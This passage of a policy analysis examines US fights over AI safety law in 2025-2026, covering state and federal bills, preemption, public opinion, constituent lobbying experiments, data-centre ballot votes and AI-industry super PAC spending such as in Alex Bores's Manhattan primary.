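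Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had objected early. Cruz offered her a five-year ban with exemptions for laws on child safety and on performers' voices and likenesses. The exemptions didn't cover laws that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and child-safety advocates argued that this loophole would make the exemptions useless. Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the ban from the bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

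The ban was less unpopular than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it. After Blackburn changed her mind, the ban was probably going to fail, and few Republicans wanted to delay Trump's budget or go on record defending a measure that was likely to lose.

The safety groups Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Encode and the Future of Life Institute campaigned against the ban, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised it in *The New York Times*. But the deal Cruz offered had exemptions for children and artists and none for catastrophic risk, which suggests that he feared other opponents more. Blackburn said she was worried about "kids, creators, and conservatives". The ban would therefore probably have failed without the safety groups. They may have helped other opponents understand the legal wording, which would be valuable but is hard to trace.

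The opponents were also defending existing policy, an advantage that Baumgartner and colleagues found mattered more than money. House leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption, this time as part of the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December.

On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. A president can't repeal a state law, so these laws remain in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. The order also asked Trump's advisers to propose a federal law that would override state AI laws but spare those on child safety. The White House seems to have made this exception to avoid the kind of opposition it met in the summer.

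### Congress in 2026

In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The federal government would take over regulating what the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois now cover, though state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards.

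Much of the federal draft resembles SB 53, including its $500 million revenue threshold and its definition of a catastrophe, but the draft was tougher. It set fines of up to $1 million a day, so a violation lasting a month could cost 30 times California's maximum. It also brought back twice-yearly independent audits, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

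Safety groups opposed the deal, which would have traded state powers for federal duties that the groups had failed to win in California. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would make federal law a ceiling on state rules instead of a floor. ARI had started running advertisements in Trahan's home state, Massachusetts, days before the draft appeared, so it seems to have objected to preemption whatever the draft offered in return. Brendan Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little in return. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although three of them had helped release it.

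On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would require risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports under uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Senate negotiators were considering a much stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on talks between Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would legally require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and the government could block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in court. This is close to what Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would also override state laws. The negotiators disagreed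 about who should run the safety tests, and had published no text by mid-September. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI than before, but unlikely to do so quickly.

The White House got its agreement sooner by making it voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies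 will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company can keep its December promise just by signing a contract. Still, California's legislators had dropped an audit requirement that wouldn't have started until 2030, and a year later six large companies promised to hire auditors within weeks. The companies may have become more worried about their own models after the incidents of 2026, or they may hope that a promise will make a law seem unnecessary. They can also break a promise more easily than a law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive consumers, but it would have to show that a broken promise had deceived them.

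After November's midterm elections, Democrats began to focus on preventing the worst harms from AI, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). They have little time to pass anything this year, because every bill that hasn't passed lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors would probably have to introduce it again.

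| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Law |
| RAISE Act, New York | Law, with duties from January 2027 |
| Illinois frontier AI law | Law |
| Executive order against state AI laws | Binds federal agencies, but repeals no state law |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Discussion draft |
| Senate proposal to block unsafe models | Under negotiation |
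| White House accord | Voluntary promise |

### Money, experts, allies or weaker demands?

These results have four common explanations: the richer side wins, or a bill passes because it has the support of respected experts, because it has the support of a broad coalition, or because it requires less. The table compares these explanations across the four finished fights.

| | Result | Richer side | Experts | Allies of the safety groups | Demand |
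|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Opponents | Divided | Many, but not Pelosi | Strong |
| SB 53 | Signed | Opponents | Governor's own report | Many, including Anthropic | Weak |
| RAISE Act | Signed after cuts | Opponents | No comparable report | Nearly the whole state Senate | Strong, then weak |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Removed | Supporters | Minor role | Both parties, state officials, parents, artists | Strong, then weaker |

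The industry was the richer side in all four fights but stopped only SB 1047, so money doesn't predict which bills became law. It is a better predictor of what the laws contain. The ban on risky releases, the large fines and California's independent audits were all dropped before a governor signed anything. Lobbyists wanted these provisions gone, but two governors' worries about driving away a valuable industry could also explain the cuts, and nobody has separated the two causes.

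The experts' report clearly helped SB 53, because Newsom had commissioned it and would have looked foolish ignoring it. Li's involvement helped especially because opponents of SB 1047 could hardly dismiss her as an alarmist. But New York passed a similar law without such a report, although it could borrow California's text. Experts seem to have the most influence when the decision-maker has asked for their advice, and even then the decision-maker may drop their costly recommendations.

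SB 1047 failed despite support from Hollywood, women's groups and youth activists. The campaign against the federal ban was more effective because it included people the decision-makers already needed. Republican senators could ignore an AI safety group more easily than their own governors or Nashville's musicians. When safety groups look for partners, they should probably focus more on finding one who matters to the undecided lawmaker than on getting many to sign a letter.

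Weaker demands are the explanation that best fits the state laws. SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author, the same governor and two of the same sponsors, so SB 53's lighter duties are a natural explanation for why Newsom signed it after vetoing SB 1047. But by 2025 he also had the experts' report and a chance to contrast himself with a Congress that had failed to act, which may also have influenced him. Weakening a demand doesn't always work, either. Cruz cut the proposed federal ban on state AI laws from ten years to five and added exemptions, but the ban still failed.

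Whether a weaker bill is worth having depends on how much protection it gives up. In a hypothetical case, a strong law would prevent ten serious accidents and a weak one would prevent two. If the weak bill has a 60% chance of passing, it prevents 1.2 accidents on average, so the strong bill is better only if its chance of passing is above 12%. This calculation leaves out how a failed bill can help later ones. Newsom probably wouldn't have commissioned the report if SB 1047 hadn't reached his desk, so that bill deserves some of the credit for SB 53 even though he vetoed it.

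The sum also depends on legislators being able to strengthen a weak law later, which preemption could prevent. If Congress adopted California's duties and stopped states from adding to them, the compromises of 2025 would become the national limit. The June draft would have ended its override of state laws after three years, but that is a long time in a field that changes every few months, and Congress could extend the override.

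## Can public concern be turned into pressure on lawmakers?

Nearly two-thirds of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. Congress still has not passed a law on catastrophic AI risk. In experiments, a few messages from constituents changed how some state legislators voted, and in November 2026 voters voted against data centres almost everywhere they had the chance. But many of those voters were thinking about their electricity bills, and few Americans seem to base their vote on the dangers of advanced AI.

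### Why a popular policy can fail

People can agree with a policy without giving it much thought, and even those who care about it may not change their vote over it. A lawmaker who wants to be re-elected worries mainly about the people who would. In a hypothetical district with 300,000 voters, 65% of them, or 195,000 people, might want AI developers to report serious accidents. If a tenth of those people count AI among their main concerns, and a tenth of that group would switch candidates over it, the lawmaker risks losing 1,950 votes, or 0.65% of the total, which would matter only in a close race.

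In 2007, 71% of Kansas voters wanted a law against smoking in indoor public places, according to Grantmakers In Health, but legislators listened to the opponents. Two health foundations then supported a campaign that included lobbying, and Kansas passed a ban in 2010. This account comes from the funders' side, and many other states were passing similar bans at the time.

In 1986 Arthur Denzau and Michael Munger set out a theory of when organised groups can prevail over voters. In their model, as Lerner describes it, a group has to offer a legislator more when constituents oppose what the group wants. For example, if a senator would lose 20,000 votes by blocking an incident-reporting bill and could win back one vote for every $50 of campaign spending (both figures are invented), the bill's opponents would have to provide $1 million in support just to leave the senator no worse off. If voters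 never heard about the bill, the opponents would have to provide almost nothing. Denzau and Munger therefore expected contributions to have some influence where voters are "divided, ignorant, or indifferent".

American voters aren't very divided about whether the government should regulate AI, but most know little about the choices involved. Hardly anyone would have noticed when California's legislators narrowed the duty to report stolen model weights. Public opinion may therefore help get some kind of law passed while organised groups decide what it contains. The state bills of 2024 and 2025 fit this pattern, since the richer side had more success weakening bills than stopping them.

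Voters who aren't paying attention today can still influence lawmakers. The political scientist Douglas Arnold argued in 1990 that lawmakers consider whether constituents could later hold them accountable. A senator may avoid casting an unpopular vote, even when nobody is watching, because an opponent could use it in an attack advertisement two years later.

### When constituents get in touch

In an early experiment, published in 2009, Daniel Bergan randomly chose which New Hampshire state legislators would get emails from supporters of an upcoming bill. The emails raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points. Legislators got about three messages each on average, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay that recommends such campaigns as cheap and neglected.

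Bergan and Rick Cole then tested phone calls in Michigan, where a coalition was campaigning in 2011 for a law requiring schools to have an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm rang constituents of randomly chosen legislators, read them a short description of the bill and asked if they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm connected those who agreed to the legislator's office. It aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator, while a control group of legislators got none (Bergan 2015, *constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*).

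Legislators in the groups that got calls were 11 to 12 points more likely to vote for the bill. Those who got more calls were no more likely to support it than those who got fewer. Advocates who can produce 66 calls should therefore probably spread them over three legislators instead of one. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a review of such studies by an education advocacy group, likewise concludes that grassroots lobbying can work with small numbers.

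It isn't clear why the calls worked. If legislators feared losing their seats, those in competitive districts should have responded more, but Bergan found no such difference. Legislators may instead have learned from the calls that somebody cared about the bill. However, the Michigan legislature has only 148 members, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between districts.

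Yan (2020) compared calls from constituents with calls from an interest group's staff. According to Camp and colleagues, Yan found no effect from the staff calls and some evidence that the constituents' calls were persuasive. Camp and colleagues also detected no effect from outside advocates in their own study. Together, the studies suggest that a safety group with $50,000 to spend on a state bill might do better to find 20 people in each of several districts than to send its own expert to the capitol.

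These results probably exaggerate what calls would do for a federal AI law. Few people phone a state legislator, while a member of the US House represents about 760,000 people and hears from constituents constantly. The anti-bullying bill also got little press coverage and had no clear party line, and Bergan expects smaller effects on well-known, polarising issues. No rich industry opposed that bill, whereas an AI company that saw calls working could pay a consulting firm to generate calls of its own.

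### The blackout of January 2012

The most famous surge of constituents contacting Congress came on 18 January 2012, when Wikipedia's editors blacked out the English-language site for 24 hours to protest two online piracy bills. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate would have let the government seek court orders requiring search engines and payment companies to cut off foreign websites that offered pirated films and music. Hollywood and the record companies supported the bills, and a Senate committee had approved PIPA unanimously.

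Thousands of other sites joined in. Google covered its logo with a black box and collected 7 million signatures on a petition. Wikipedia's blackout page let readers look up their representatives, and more than 8 million did. ProPublica, a news organisation tracking members' positions, counted 80 supporters and 31 opponents in Congress before the blackout, and 65 supporters and 101 opponents the day after. On 20 January the leaders handling the two bills postponed both, and neither came back.

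The White House had already criticised parts of the bills a few days before the blackout, and their sponsors had started to drop the most disputed provision, which would have blocked website addresses. Without the blackout, Congress might have passed a weaker version later that year, so the protest probably stopped bills that would otherwise only have been delayed and rewritten.

An AI safety group would struggle to repeat this. It doesn't own a website that half the country uses, and some of the companies that do would oppose it. The protesters also had the easier job of stopping a bill shortly before a vote, and they could state their request in one sentence. A fight over federal preemption could offer similar conditions, but a campaign for a detailed new law on testing and audits would not.

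### What Americans think about AI

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. The wording affected the size of the gap, because many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. The table shows the wording of several polls. Its figures come from Pew Research Center (2026); *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026); *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026); *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026); and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026).

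| Poll in 2026 | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? | More concerned than excited 52%, equally 37%, more excited 9% |
| Pew Research Center, February | How fast is AI advancing? | Too quickly 63%, about the right pace 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| AP-NORC, September (Ortutay and Sanders) | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
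| AP-NORC, September (Ortutay and Sanders) | How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | Extremely or very important, about 80% |
| YouGov, September | How serious are the risks of AI? | Very serious: Democrats 53%, independents 45%, Republicans 29% |

Polls disagree about whether concern is still growing. YouGov reported in September that concerns were rising quickly. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, but has stayed between 50% and 52% since, even as AI has become far more capable. The public already agrees with safety groups but does not give the issue high priority.

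Voters rank other issues above AI. In Gallup's survey before the midterms, their top concerns were the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). In NBC's exit poll, 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress and 89% said the same of the cost of living, compared with 56% for AI and data centres (pollster Alex Lundry, *Data Center Doldrums*, 2026).

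Even that 56% depends heavily on the wording. A survey by TrueDot.ai, which OpenAI paid for, randomly split its sample in two. Interviewers asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". They first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. Just 33% of that half said data centres had influenced them. Only 3% of the whole sample named data centres as their most important issue. OpenAI has an interest in a low number, but it would be hard to fake the difference between two random halves through slanted wording, because Lundry gives both questions.

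People who do want to base their vote on AI may not know whom to vote for. According to Labow, AP-NORC found that 23% trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither. Either party could still win over worried voters, but until one does, a lawmaker has little to lose by ignoring the issue.

### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 went against the data centres, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lundry, who built a tracker of the votes, counted 46 out of 47. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of large industrial projects. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on the city council's rezoning of about 546 acres for data centres, then overturned it by about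 80%.

Many people felt strongly enough about AI data centres to vote on the issue. In May, Gallup found that about seven in ten Americans opposed having one in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In Piqua, Ohio, voters removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a Meta data centre. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

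Sources disagree about whether the issue decided those larger races. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points to the majority who told exit pollsters it was a top issue for them. Lundry thinks the election was about affordability, and that data centres were a part of it that people could see and vote against. The exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) support Lundry, since most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their community but still voted for Republican candidates. A local ballot measure let them vote against a data centre and still support their party.

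The results were also more lopsided when the question was more concrete. In Lundry's count, the side that wanted restrictions averaged 81% when the ballot asked whether people wanted data centres, and 51% when it asked about procedural rules that didn't mention data centres. This is discouraging for safety groups, because most of what they want is procedural, such as audits, incident reports and published plans.

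### Does this anger help with catastrophic risk?

Voters worried about data centres mostly aren't worried about losing control of AI. In the TrueDot survey, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main concern about data centres, compared with 15% for harms from AI itself. A company can address the concern about bills by paying for its own power station, and a town can address it by sending the data centre elsewhere, but neither step would require anyone to test an AI model before release.

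Fear of job losses may be a better link between public concern and AI safety policy, since it is about what AI can do. In a June Pew Research Center survey, 71% of Americans said AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. But a model that passes every safety test could still put people out of work, and the obvious remedies for that are retraining, taxes and limits on replacing workers.

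Anger over data centres could still help AI safety policy indirectly. Lawmakers who have watched colleagues lose over AI infrastructure may be less willing to defend the industry on any issue, and new members who promised to stand up to AI companies need bills to support. Local campaigns have also built the kind of network that safety groups lack. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots movement, backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages and won all of them (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). In 2025, child-safety groups, musicians and governors helped defeat the federal ban on state AI laws, though they didn't share the safety groups' main worry. Data-centre campaigners could do the same in the next preemption fight.

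Restrictions on data centres may also slow AI development directly by limiting computing power. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity. People who think slower progress is safer would welcome a slowdown, but developers may build in other states instead, or abroad, where American safety laws would be harder to enforce.

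A close alliance with local campaigners against data centres is risky for AI safety groups, because data centres divide the parties in Congress more than AI safety does. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, but the parties were close on safety and regulation. If Republicans start to see safety rules as part of a Democratic campaign against data centres, safety groups could lose Senate votes they need. They would probably do better to work with the campaigners on particular bills than to merge the two causes.

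It should be possible to tell by the end of 2027 whether public anger about data centres made lawmakers more likely to support AI safety bills. If members who campaigned against data centres sponsor bills on AI testing and incident reporting more often than similar members who didn't, the anger probably helped.

### Open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

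Open letters cost very little money, and the main risk is to the signatories' reputations. Some early signatures on the March letter turned out to be fake. Four researchers whose paper the letter cited complained that it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Six months later, anyone who thought the alarm was exaggerated could also point out that nothing terrible had happened.

In April 2023 a group of members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act published a reply to the letter. They didn't accept its more alarming claims, but they promised rules for very powerful AI and called for a global summit. Parliament's lead negotiators had already proposed strict rules for systems like ChatGPT, so the letter probably gave them a public reason to continue rather than giving them a new idea.

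The statement on extinction risk that followed in May contained no specific policy demand, which made it easy for company chief executives to sign. Its closest link to policy is the Bletchley summit. But Sunak had already heard from some of those executives in person, so the statement may have helped him justify the summit more than it persuaded him to hold it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a stronger statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at almost everything, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, but no major government has adopted the ban. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published the same month, just under two-thirds of adults supported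 an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. A campaign group chose those questions, but the AP-NORC results are consistent with the survey's findings.

The letters' effect on public opinion is hard to isolate. Concern jumped between late 2022 and mid-2023, when both 2023 letters came out, but millions of people also first used ChatGPT in those months. No comparable event coincided with the 2025 statement, and concern in Pew Research Center's surveys rose only from 50% in June 2025 to 52% a year later, which could be chance.

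A senator can learn from a list of eminent names what some scientists believe, but not whether anyone in the state will vote based on the issue. The institute could have sorted its American signatories by district and asked each of them to phone their own representative about a specific bill. That would have cost little more than the letter and been much closer to what worked in Michigan.

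## Does election spending buy influence over AI policy?

Few voters will punish a lawmaker over AI unprompted, but super PACs can pay to prompt them. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. By comparison, parties and outside groups spent $4.4 billion independently of candidates in the 2024 cycle (FEC, 2025). The AI money probably decided very few races. Its largest effect may have been to make the industry's PACs warier of attacking lawmakers who support AI regulation.

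### Replacement, fear and gratitude

Suppose a member of the House plans to sponsor the hypothetical researcher's incident-reporting bill, and an industry super PAC has $2 million to stop it.

The PAC could try to replace the member. This works only if its advertisements change the result of the election and the new member disagrees with the old one about AI.

The spender could also try to frighten the member and any colleagues who are watching. A person can give a House candidate at most $3,500 per election, so matching $2 million in attack ads takes more than 570 donors giving the maximum. Even a member who expects to win may decide that an incident-reporting bill isn't worth months of fundraising calls. This tactic costs least when the threat alone is enough, but its influence is then hard to observe.

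The PAC could instead help a friendlier candidate and count on gratitude, since the candidate will know who paid. Candidates who would win anyway are the safest to support but have the least reason to be grateful. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, mentioning donors got a group better meetings but no detectable change in support for its bill, and gratitude may work the same way.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said the PACs are partly helping friends and hurting opponents, and partly "sending a signal to other politicians" (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

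### Do advertisements change votes?

Campaign ads change few votes in general elections. In 2018 Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of how much campaign contact and advertising affect voters' choice of candidate was zero. Most people already know which party they will vote for. But most of those experiments tested canvassing, phone calls and mail rather than television ads. In 2022 Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw studied television advertising from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighbouring counties whose viewers saw different numbers of ads. They found that advertising does win votes, and more in races for Congress and state office than in presidential races.

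Voters are easier to persuade in primaries, because the candidates belong to the same party and voters often know little about them. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could change votes there. The effects may not last, though. In an experiment during the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, television ads raised a candidate's support considerably, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week.

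Counting winners and losers is a poor way to judge the effect of election spending. Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025) reports that super PACs spent $46 million on New York City's 2025 primaries and failed in most of the competitive races where they spent heavily. But PACs often spend most when their candidate is in trouble, just as companies lobby hardest against bills that look likely to pass, so the losing candidates might have done even worse without the money.

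The research suggests that an AI super PAC is most likely to change the result of an election when the race is a close primary. Public First, the safety-minded network, spent $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee in North Carolina's Democratic primary in March. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported her ahead by little more than 1,000 votes, and she went on to win. The ads could well have decided a race that close, but so could many other factors.

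### The crypto precedent

The AI industry copied its election strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Fairshake put about $200 million into the 2024 elections. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, and also opposed Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown lost his seat, and Fairshake claimed credit. In July 2025, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value such as one dollar.

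Fairshake's part in this is easy to overstate. Donald Trump won Ohio by 11 points in 2024 while Brown lost by less than four, so Brown did much better than his party's presidential candidate. Republicans won the Senate that year, so Brown would have lost the committee chair even if he had kept his seat. Trump had also promised to support crypto. The best evidence for Fairshake's influence is that 18 Senate Democrats voted for the stablecoin law. Some may have feared becoming its next target, and others probably just liked the bill.

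In 2026 a Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A PAC that backed the same 74 favourites and picked at random in the other 18 races would expect to win 83 of the 92, or 90%. The win rate therefore mostly measures how many safe candidates a PAC chooses.

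Fairshake lost three of the four competitive general elections it entered. The crypto industry spent $64 million in Ohio to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. Crypto PACs did better in competitive primaries and runoffs, where $30.8 million of their $48.5 million went to winners. The research on advertising would predict this pattern, although the PACs may simply have chosen stronger candidates.

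About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to losing campaigns, but this figure can mislead too, because one expensive race accounts for so much of it. White makes the more useful point that Fairshake's power in Congress depended on lawmakers fearing it. They have less reason to fear it after Brown's return.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a promise of $100 million to fight tougher AI laws. One of its leaders, Josh Vlasto, was also a spokesman for Fairshake, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push against tougher AI laws* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Public First followed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. The table draws mainly on Citation Needed's pages *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, which compile federal filings. Public First's fundraising claim comes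 from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One national framework in place of stricter state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no preemption without a comprehensive federal law |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
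| Affiliated 501(c)(4) | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic and its staff |
| Says it has raised | More than $140 million by April 2026 | More than $80 million by June 2026 |
| Election spending in federal filings | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races, to October |

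The fundraising claims are hard to check. Leading the Future announced $140 million to Axios, but its filings show $80.8 million. The difference may be pledges, or gifts to its nonprofit, which doesn't have to name donors. Most of Public First's money also goes through a nonprofit.

The two networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. According to CNBC, Leading the Future supports the final version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul had weakened. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, accepts that federal law could override state laws if it dealt with the problem thoroughly.

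Neither side relies on voters caring about AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-linked super PACs had given at least seven Texas candidates for Congress more than $2.8 million in support. The groups used generic names, including Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values, and ran ads that didn't mention AI. A win for one of these candidates wouldn't show what voters think of AI, but the candidate would still know which groups had helped.

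### Alex Bores and the Manhattan primary

Alex Bores, a state Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for the open seat in New York's 12th district, in central Manhattan. The Democratic primary there usually decides who wins the seat. In November 2025 the network Leading the Future announced that it would try to stop him. An early ad warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" (WYSU, 2026). Bores was eager to publicise the millions that Trump donors had given the network (City & State, 2026).

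Super PACs that favoured regulation then spent heavily to help Bores. On 23 June 2026 he finished second to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

Sources differ widely on how much was spent on Bores's side. Nguyen (2026), in *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election*, counted every super PAC with technology money behind it. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* also gives a separate figure for the Public First network. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* and Citation Needed list the spending of Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's Democratic arm. The earliest figure is from that PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed two weeks before the vote.

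| Source | Date of figure | What it counts | Spending for Bores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | 10 June | Its own spending | $3.9 million |
| Politico | Late June | Public First network | About $12 million |
| Politico | Late June | All supportive super PACs | More than $18 million |
| Nguyen | 23 June | All super PACs with technology money | $19.4 million |
| Citation Needed | October | Jobs and Democracy PAC | $13.2 million |
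| Transformer | 1 December | Jobs and Democracy PAC | $15.0 million |

Most of the differences come from each source's date and which groups it includes. Politico's two figures imply about $6 million from groups outside the Public First network. The main ones were You Can Push Back, which the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen created, and Dream NYC, whose largest early donor worked at Anthropic. Adding that $6 million to each of the two later figures for Jobs and Democracy PAC gives $19 million to $21 million in support of Bores. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him.

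The remaining $1.8 million gap between the two trackers is harder to explain. In August the PAC told the Federal Election Commission that its accounts listed a payment and its reimbursement separately, although they cancelled out (Jobs and Democracy PAC's *Miscellaneous Electronic Submission to the FEC* (2026)). A tracker that counted only the payment would overstate the total, but it isn't clear that this payment was related to Bores.

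Supporters of regulation say the attacks on Bores backfired. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and then came within a few thousand votes of winning. The timing is some evidence for this. A poll published on 21 May showed Bores level with Lasher. By 4 June, Transformer had counted only $5.5 million for Bores and $4.2 million against him, so he had caught up before most of his allies' money arrived. But Bores had started as a little-known candidate, and an ordinary campaign might also have raised his support a good deal.

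The same timing is discouraging for Public First. Bores's supporters spent about another $14 million between 4 June and the primary, and he still lost a race that had looked even. Leading the Future also roughly doubled its spending in those weeks, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind Lasher. The last $14 million doesn't seem to have won Bores many votes, though one poll can't show exactly where the race stood before it was spent.

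The money also made it harder for Bores to choose his own message. According to Nguyen, his campaign hadn't planned to make AI safety its main theme, and the super PACs pushed the AI safety label onto him. Politico found at least eight new social media accounts promoting Bores that showed signs of a link to You Can Push Back, which declined to comment. A candidate can't legally coordinate with a supportive super PAC, so he has little control over what it does on his behalf.

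If Leading the Future wanted a friendlier member of Congress than Bores, it failed. Lasher supports a moratorium on data centres, which Bores did not support. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, said it wouldn't be crazy to argue that the network should have backed Bores. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

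### The general election

After the primaries, the AI networks mostly avoided close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

Its largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where its committees supported the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Democrat Annie Andrews called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Stan put the spending on Graham at $4.8 million, and Citation Needed later compiled filings showing $5.2 million. Some of that money supported Graham in her primary runoff, but $4.8 million is about 6% of all AI super PAC spending, so the final share in contested races was probably somewhat higher than Sledge's 5%.

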